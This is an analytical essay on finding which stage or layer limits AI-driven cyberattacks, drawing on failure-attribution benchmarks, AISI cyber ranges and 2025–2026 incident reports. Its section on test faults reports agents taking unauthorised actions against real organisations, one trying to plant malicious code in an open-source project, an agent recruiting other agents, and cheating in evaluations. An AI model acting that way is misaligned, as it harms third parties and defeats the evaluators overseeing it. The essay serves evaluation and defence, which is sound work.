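Reading the log of a failed run to work out what went wrong would take much less effort than running these experiments. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a benchmark called Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles work together. The systems were answering ordinary questions that require research on the web or in files and are unrelated to cyberattacks. For each failure, the solver has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

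The definition of a decisive mistake relies on a thought experiment that replaces the agent's action at one step with a correct one and adjusts the later actions accordingly. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs by this definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so a method that disagrees with the benchmark is not always wrong.

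Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistakes by reading the whole log at once, by going through it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing.

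In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the test with five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate method that maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. They also tested it on 300 logs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers insert errors so that they know the cause of each failure.

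| Study | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs, five models | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs, five models | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, best result | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, best result | 85.4% | 80.3% |

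The higher scores on Who&When Pro largely reflect an easier test. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the whole log, it found the right step in 17.9% of cases on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro, perhaps because deliberately inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones. Deng and colleagues' own method does much worse on long logs, finding the right step only 17.2% of the time on the longest Who&When logs, which have 33 to 130 steps. A complete attack can take at least as many steps, so automated diagnosis is least accurate on the long logs where evaluators would need it most.

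Zheng and colleagues argue that models can detect more than they report. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models, and it often found the decisive step when the models did not. For one seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the shorter logs rose from at most 14% with prompting to 48% with the classifier. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up patterns in the benchmark as well as knowledge already in the model.

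Diagnoses can be useful even when many of them are wrong. In one of the systems that Zhang, Yin and colleagues studied, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions for spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when they used the existing method of analysing failures. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human labels, because the researchers acted on the diagnoses and measured the whole system again.

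For an attack pipeline, however, naming an agent or a step does not identify a layer. All the agents in the automatically generated Who&When systems ran on the same model, GPT-4o. If the web-browsing agent is to blame, the cause may be the model, the agent's instructions or a poor browsing tool. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and flaws in system design did as much harm as the mistakes of individual models. It also warns that a single failure may be due to a real defect, an unlucky random choice, the environment or some combination of these. Some newer methods deal with this by running small experiments, in which they repair a step and run the agent again, rather than by reading a log.

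Even perfect diagnoses could identify the wrong limiting stage, because the definition of a decisive mistake assumes that the later steps go well once the agent has corrected the early one. Suppose an agent passes the first stage of a task in 40% of runs, and the second stage in 10% of the runs that reach it. Out of 100 runs, 60 fail at the first stage, 36 fail at the second and 4 succeed. Most failures happen at the first stage, but making that stage always succeed would raise the overall success rate only from 4% to 10%, while making the second stage always succeed would raise it to 40%.

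## Trials of the whole attack chain

Evaluators can test the whole chain in a single run instead of combining separate scores. They do this on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent must complete a long sequence of attack steps. If the agent succeeds, the model, scaffolding and budget were together sufficient for that target. If it fails, the evaluators still have to work out where it got stuck and why.

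### What AISI's ranges measure

AISI's experts build a range by arranging machines, services and deliberate vulnerabilities into a chain of steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an attacker would get in. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

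The agent works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI records how many steps it completes. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says AISI committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three complete runs, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average, and the three complete runs account for about four fifths of the difference between the two models' averages.

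AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished this range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second, so the improvement could be due to chance. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%. Those 80 runs would cost about $7,000 at $85 each, AISI's rough figure for a full run with Opus 4.6.

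Sources differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation, while AISI's May 2026 post reports 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Either way, one more success in ten attempts is weak evidence of a difference.

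The small number of runs also matters for policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies should add safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent the decision from depending on one lucky run, but with the paper's chosen method, one success always meets it, however many runs fail. The rule can also miss a capable model, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

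### Cooling Tower and the stages that nobody reached

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not complete it. AISI explains that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it had enough of the industrial skills to finish sometimes. The earlier checkpoint may have had them too, but we can't tell because AISI changed the whole model rather than giving the earlier checkpoint a way past the IT sections.

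A score of zero on a range is hard to interpret because different weaknesses can produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets through the IT part 5% of the time and then completes the industrial part 90% of the time. It will finish 4.5% of its runs, so ten runs will probably include no successes. If the two percentages were swapped, the result would be the same, but the industrial part would be the limiting one. Evaluators could distinguish the two cases by starting some runs at the industrial part.

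The number of steps is not a good guide to difficulty either. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the first checkpoint finished The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but not Cooling Tower, which has seven.

### Finding the stage from milestones

Evaluators can often locate the difficult stage by recording how far each run gets. AISI marks important points in The Last Ones as milestones, nine of them according to The Decoder. Suppose a range has two milestones before the finish, and ten runs give these invented results:

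| Part of the range | Runs that started it | Runs that completed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first milestone | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| First to second milestone | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Second milestone to finish | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The three rates multiply to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, the overall success rate of 3 in 10, because each rate counts only the runs that completed the earlier stages. The middle stage limits success the most here. If it always succeeded and the other rates stayed the same, 60% of the runs would finish.

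Unlike scores from isolated tests, rates measured in trials of the whole chain reflect interactions between stages. For example, an agent may find a password early on that makes a later step easy, or it may lose track of what it has found.

Even so, the last rate in the table comes from only four runs. Evaluators need the record of each run to calculate any of the rates, because an average number of steps is not enough.

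Milestones also don't identify the limiting layer. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of progress cannot show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long run.

On AISI's narrow tasks, which test skills in isolation, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. If GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar individual skills, they may differ in how well they sustain a long attack. Alternatively, the narrow tasks may not cover the skill GLM-5.2 needed after step 11, or the scaffolding may suit Claude better, since AISI did not try to optimise its setup for the open models. AISI treats the result from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

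An experiment that changes one layer could separate these explanations. If better scaffolding got GLM-5.2 past step 11, for example, the model's weak cyber skills would not have been the whole problem. If the model still failed when it started at that step with everything it needed, poor planning over the earlier steps could not be the cause.

### Why one chain gave 0.084 and the range gave 0.60

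Range results and stage-by-stage estimates can differ widely, as they do in the work of Anterola and colleagues. To estimate how much damage AI could add each year, they need the chance that an attacker succeeds in taking over a large organisation's network. In Appendix B.5, they calculate it from SaferAI's estimates for a ransomware attack:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

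The factors are the chances of gaining access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, collecting data, taking the data out and encrypting files. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives 0.60 for the same quantity, about seven times the product of the factors. The researchers call this mismatch an "open modelling question" and use 0.60 in their damage estimates.

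The mismatch is smaller for each stage than for the whole chain. If each of seven stages succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds about 8% of the time; if each succeeds 93% of the time, the chain succeeds 60% of the time. Several differences between the two calculations could explain a gap of this size.

SaferAI's figures describe a criminal group without useful AI, while the range result describes one of the strongest AI models of spring 2026. The two numbers estimate different quantities, although Anterola and colleagues treat them as estimates of the same one. Both could be accurate and still differ because the AI was better at the task than the group.

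The same paper's table of attacks without AI gives a third figure, a 50% chance of success for this kind of attack, which is about six times the product of the stages' success probabilities. Anterola and colleagues chose the table's values to make total damage match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, so the 50% is not independent evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

**Different stages.** The Last Ones gives the agent its initial access, so the first factor doesn't apply. SaferAI's 50% chance of running malicious code largely reflects antivirus and monitoring software, which the range lacks. The range also ends with control of the network, whereas the ransomware attack goes on to encrypt files. Removing these factors one at a time brings the two results much closer:

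| Stages included | Product |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.084 |
| Without gaining access | 0.14 |
| Also without running malicious code | 0.28 |
| Also without encrypting files | 0.35 |

The last figure lies within the 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10, which runs from 0.26 to 0.88. Leaving out the second factor completely is generous, because the agent still has to run commands on the range. The remaining factors still describe attackers without AI. Even so, the table shows that differences in what the two calculations cover could explain most of the gap.

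AISI builds a route to the goal into the range, but a real company may have no complete route that an attacker could use, so the stage estimates have to allow for this. The agent can also keep trying on the range until its tokens run out, because nobody removes it from the network.

Anterola and colleagues list neglected correlation between stages among their simplifications. But they define each factor as the chance of success given that all earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the factors is correct whatever the correlation. Correlation matters only if the factors are really overall success rates. In that case, the true chance that the whole chain succeeds could be well above the product of 0.084, but it could not exceed 0.50, the chance of the least likely stage, so correlation alone can't raise it to 0.60.

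**Rough estimates.** Anterola and colleagues vary two of the seven factors, those for spreading to other machines and taking data out, and the product ranges from about 0.05 to 0.12. Holding the other five fixed makes the result look more certain than it is. The product is 0.002 if every factor takes the lowest value in SaferAI's plausible range, and 0.45 if every factor takes the highest.

These explanations overlap, so we can't divide the gap neatly between them. Evaluators could measure some of them by running the same model on the same range under different conditions, such as starting outside the network or with antivirus software switched on. They could also have people attempt the range without AI, which would give a fairer comparison with SaferAI's estimates.

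The two kinds of attack on large companies in the model add $18 billion a year to the estimated damage if the probability of success is 0.60, but would add about $2.5 billion if it is 0.084. Neither probability suits a real company. The 0.60 comes from an undefended network that the agent could already access. If gaining access succeeded 60% of the time, as SaferAI estimates for its attackers, including this stage alone would reduce 0.60 to 0.36.

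The two approaches also give different limiting stages. In the product, the limiting stage is running malicious code, which has the lowest chance of success, and taking data out is one of the easier stages. But Anterola and colleagues report that AISI's study of The Last Ones found the bottlenecks in spreading to other machines and taking data out. A defender who relied on the product might therefore concentrate on a stage that was not the main obstacle for the agents on the range. However, the range cannot show whether gaining access or avoiding antivirus software would have stopped them earlier.

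### When the test itself is at fault

A failed run may also result from a mistake in the test. In July 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In several of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. An evaluator who didn't notice the mistake could blame the model for failing a task that, as described, had no permitted solution.

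The agents had open internet access, and in 10 of the 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It thinks the difficulty of the task and the faulty instructions contributed, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

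In this incident, the agent looked for routes that a fault tree of the planned steps would not have included. If one of them had led to a solution, a simple success count would have recorded the attack chain as completed, even though the agent had avoided it.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and it left behind accounts and material that later agents found and used. The confidence intervals above assume independent runs. If one run helps another, ten successes may provide much less information than ten independent ones.

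AISI also reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how an agent reached the end of a range before they count the run as a success. They also need to check why an agent stopped before they attribute its failure to a layer.

### Ranges with defenders

AISI ran The Last Ones and Cooling Tower without active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

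Defenders can lower an agent's success rate even if they make no step harder. Suppose an agent finishes an undefended 32-step range 60% of the time, and defenders are then added who have a 2% chance at each step of noticing and removing it. If these chances are independent, an agent that attempts every step once avoids removal 52% of the time, so its overall success rate falls to about 31%. If the chance of removal is 5% per step, the success rate falls to about 12%. Each retry would give the defenders another chance to notice the agent. The limiting factor could then be the agent's ability to stay unnoticed, which an undefended range doesn't require.

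In April 2026, AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response. GPT-6 Astra has since solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. In late November 2026, AISI's list of posts included none devoted to results on a range with active defenders, so the best public evidence on defended networks comes from other sources.

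AISI has, however, tried models on a real system that it had not designed as a test. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, where it tests changes. AISI reports finding and fixing several real problems. This suggests that the models' skills extend beyond networks with planted weaknesses, but AISI's staff directed the search and did not have to avoid a security team.

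*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes an open set of ranges that includes some defences. The models tested exploited real weaknesses in web applications, moved through simulated company networks and got past some of the protections on individual machines. But their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with long attack chains after gaining entry. When they faced defences, they also left warning signs that defenders could have used to interrupt an attack that would have succeeded on an undefended range.

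*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems, and concluded that the effectiveness of the defence depended critically on the criteria for success. For example, a defender who removes a weakness but takes the service offline has succeeded only if the criteria don't require the service to stay available. Similarly, an analyst building a fault tree for a defended range has to decide whether the top event is any intrusion, control of the network or lasting damage.

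The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended company network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (September 2026) reports that each model received its own attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or any supporting software. The firm measured how far each model progressed from first access to full administrative control, using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors instead of the models' own accounts. Half of the score came from this test and half from a separate test of finding flaws in compiled software.

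Only Claude Mythos reached the end of the attack chain. Booz Allen had removed the scaffolding to measure what the models could do alone, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who use good scaffolding. The article's title indicates that cheap software was enough to erase the firm's ranking. A defended range makes the target more realistic, but evaluators still have to vary the other layers to find out which one limits the attack.

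## What reports of real attacks say about the limiting layer

Reports of real attacks can show which layers matter outside a test, because no evaluator built the target and the operators have their own aims. Reports from late 2025 to December 2026 mostly point to two layers, the operators' time and the target's defences. AI has let operators do much more in the same time, and the defences often had well-known weaknesses. But investigators see only some attacks and only part of each one.

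### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

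Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided at a few points whether to continue, such as before the AI began exploiting a weakness or took data out. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

If the operators' time had been the only limit, cutting their share of the work to 10–20% would have let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations, assuming each operation still took the same total work.

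A small share of the work can still be indispensable. The approvals may have prevented serious mistakes or been a formality. To find out, someone would have to compare runs with and without them.

The results from Claude were unreliable and included credentials that did not work, so the group had to check Claude's work, which held the campaign back. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more reliable model or more people to check the results would have helped, but Anthropic gives no figures for comparing the two. The group also depended on access to Claude, which it lost when Anthropic banned its accounts.

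Even if "a handful" means five, about 25 of the 30 targets had no confirmed breach. Anthropic does not give a breakdown of where those attempts stopped. The defences may have held, the model may have failed, or Anthropic may have interrupted the attackers before they got in. Without this information, nobody can tell which layer limited the campaign most.

### When the scaffolding became public

The espionage group was well resourced and built its own framework, but in 2026 attackers could use an existing one, ARTEX. It is an open-source AI framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an FBI alert of 13 November, dates the malicious use of ARTEX to at least August. According to the alert, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at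 once.

The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to circulate. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it supports the earlier argument that scaffolds become a commodity once someone publishes them.

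Attackers may not have needed the best models. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, had worked well enough for many of these groups. If so, a frontier model is not in every minimal cut set for this kind of attack.

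The timing also suggests that scaffolding had been limiting many attackers. ARTEX came out in July, its misuse began within weeks, and British officials date a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. But scaffolding may not explain the whole rise, because cheap open models were improving during the same months and investigators could recognise the framework more easily once agencies had described it. Attackers also had at least five other frameworks to choose from, so ARTEX may not have been necessary.

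People now appear to do less in some attacks than they did in 2025. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), a summary of Google's findings, reports that one framework wrote and launched exploits without human input. In the 2025 campaign, a person approved that step. Not every attack pipeline therefore needs human approval, although ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks described in the FBI's more recent warning.

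The limiting layer probably differs between attackers. A state group with skilled staff mainly gains more working time from AI, while a group without such staff may also gain expertise. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks.

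### Familiar weaknesses in the target

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

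The agency nevertheless credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". They worked faster than people without them, searched more exhaustively, adjusted immediately after a failure and cost little to run at scale. These advantages can help an attacker a great deal without making the attacker any better at the hardest step.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of organisations have left a known weakness exposed, and that any attacker who looks will find it. A group that can examine 50 organisations a month by hand will breach one every two months on average. If an AI agent lets it examine 2,000 a month, it will breach about 20. The group's chance of breaching any one organisation is still 1%, so a test that measured only success per target would show no uplift.

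In this example, only the attackers' lack of time protected the exposed organisations, and AI removed much of that protection. Martin reports the NCSC's similar point that a forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an attacker can now find it in minutes. Defences still limit attacks on organisations without such weaknesses. If half of the exposed organisations fixed their weaknesses, the group would breach 10 a month instead of 20.

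In fault tree terms, nearly every attack the NCSC saw included at least one event that good practice would have prevented. The events that good practice prevents are therefore close to a path set for those attacks, but not necessarily for all possible attacks. Attackers have little reason to try harder routes while easy ones work. Some would switch routes if the easy ones closed, like Schneier's burglar, who turned to threats when the bribe became too expensive. The number of successful attacks might then fall by less than the NCSC's finding suggests.

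The FBI's warning of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, describes "largely automated" attacks that quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. It advises defenders to remove exposures on the paths to critical systems instead of simply working down a general list of severity ratings.

This is close to the reasoning behind cut sets. A severity rating usually describes a single weakness, but a minor weakness can complete a cut set or appear in many of them. A network with 20 minor weaknesses has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these would be useless to an attacker, and a person might not have the patience to check them all, but an automated search can check many more.

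A defence also has to act in time. The FBI's November alert mentions intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A security team that takes four hours to respond could interrupt a two-day intrusion but would be too late for one of these. The FBI therefore recommends automating basic containment, such as isolating an affected machine, and having people review it afterwards.

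That does not require handing the defence over to an AI agent. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Human responders may also be in short supply. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms are struggling with the rise in attacks, although others disagree. If responders are overstretched, an organisation's defences can weaken even when its own network has not changed.

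### What incident reports cannot show

Many failed attacks leave no public trace, which can make the wrong stage look like the bottleneck. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 900 fail to gain access, 80 get in but fail later, and 20 succeed. Making access certain would raise the number of successes to 200, while making the later stages certain would raise it to only 100. But if investigators hear only about the 100 attempts that got in, they will see 80 failures at the later stages and none at the first. Google DeepMind's 12,000 recorded attempts do not show where attackers got stuck, so they do not provide the missing failure counts.

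Some successful attacks also go undetected. The NCSC found the new frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but quiet attacks are less likely to reach its records. It also warns that future frameworks may emphasize stealth more.

Investigators usually know only part of the attacker's setup. Anthropic could observe how the espionage group used Claude, but it can't see activity on other companies' models. An agency that examines a victim's network may find that an attacker worked faster than a person could, but not necessarily which model the attacker used, how many attempts failed or how skilled the operators were. To compare layers, analysts would need both the model provider's records and the evidence from the victim's network for the same attack.

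There is also no comparison with the same attack carried out without AI, so we can't tell whether it would have failed without the model, even though the model did 80% to 90% of the work. A well-resourced state group might have breached the same few organisations by hand, only more slowly. In that case, AI would have made the attack faster and cheaper but no more likely to succeed. For an inexperienced group, the same share of work could determine whether an attack is possible at all.

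Even the overall trend is hard to establish. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which it dated to September. These statements may be compatible because AI-assisted attacks can increase without matching the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's finding may also reflect incidents that took weeks to investigate.

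The organisations that publish these reports decide what to disclose. The FBI's December warning gives no incident count and, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, does not identify the agencies attacked or those responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without more detail, nobody can calculate how often each stage of an attack succeeds, though agencies may have good reasons for withholding it.

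Companies also have commercial interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes the company's own defence product alongside its threat findings, and Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign recommends using AI for defence. This does not make their observations false. The NCSC does not sell such products and also reports faster and cheaper attacks, which is reassuring. But part of its job is to persuade organisations to fix preventable weaknesses, so it has its own reason to emphasise them.

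### Agreement and conflict with experiments

The incidents are consistent with the experiments in which a full harness performed much better than a bare one. They provide little evidence about whether attackers gain by switching between good frameworks, a change that made hardly any difference in Liu and Han's coding tests. RAND's finding that an agent could solve security challenges without expert instructions is also consistent with the FBI's statement about attackers with minimal expertise. In both cases, however, the evidence is strongest for poorly defended targets.

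The undefended ranges in the previous section may therefore be more realistic than they seem, at least for organisations that have neglected basic security. They are a poor guide to attacks on organisations that respond quickly, because noisy activity, which carried no penalty in AISI's ranges, would give those defenders a chance to intervene.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that AI mostly offered attackers speed and scale. The NCSC described attacks in late 2026 in similar terms, although the best models had become much better in between. This may be because many attackers use cheap or older models, or because known weaknesses are so common that attackers do not need better models. Incident reports cannot show which explanation is right, because an attack that succeeds by an easy route does not show whether the attacker could have managed a harder one.

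Tests of the strongest models are more worrying. On 1 December 2026, a week after its finding about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the post followed the news that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which had no planted flaw. The two NCSC posts are consistent because the earlier one concerns what attackers have been doing and the later one concerns what the best models can do.

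In an older forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase attacks on systems that lacked security fixes, which matches the incidents of late 2026. It also expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps find and exploit flaws. If attackers gain cheap access to models that do this reliably, installing published fixes will block a smaller share of their routes, because no fix exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Defenders would then depend more on limiting what an intruder can reach and on responding in time.
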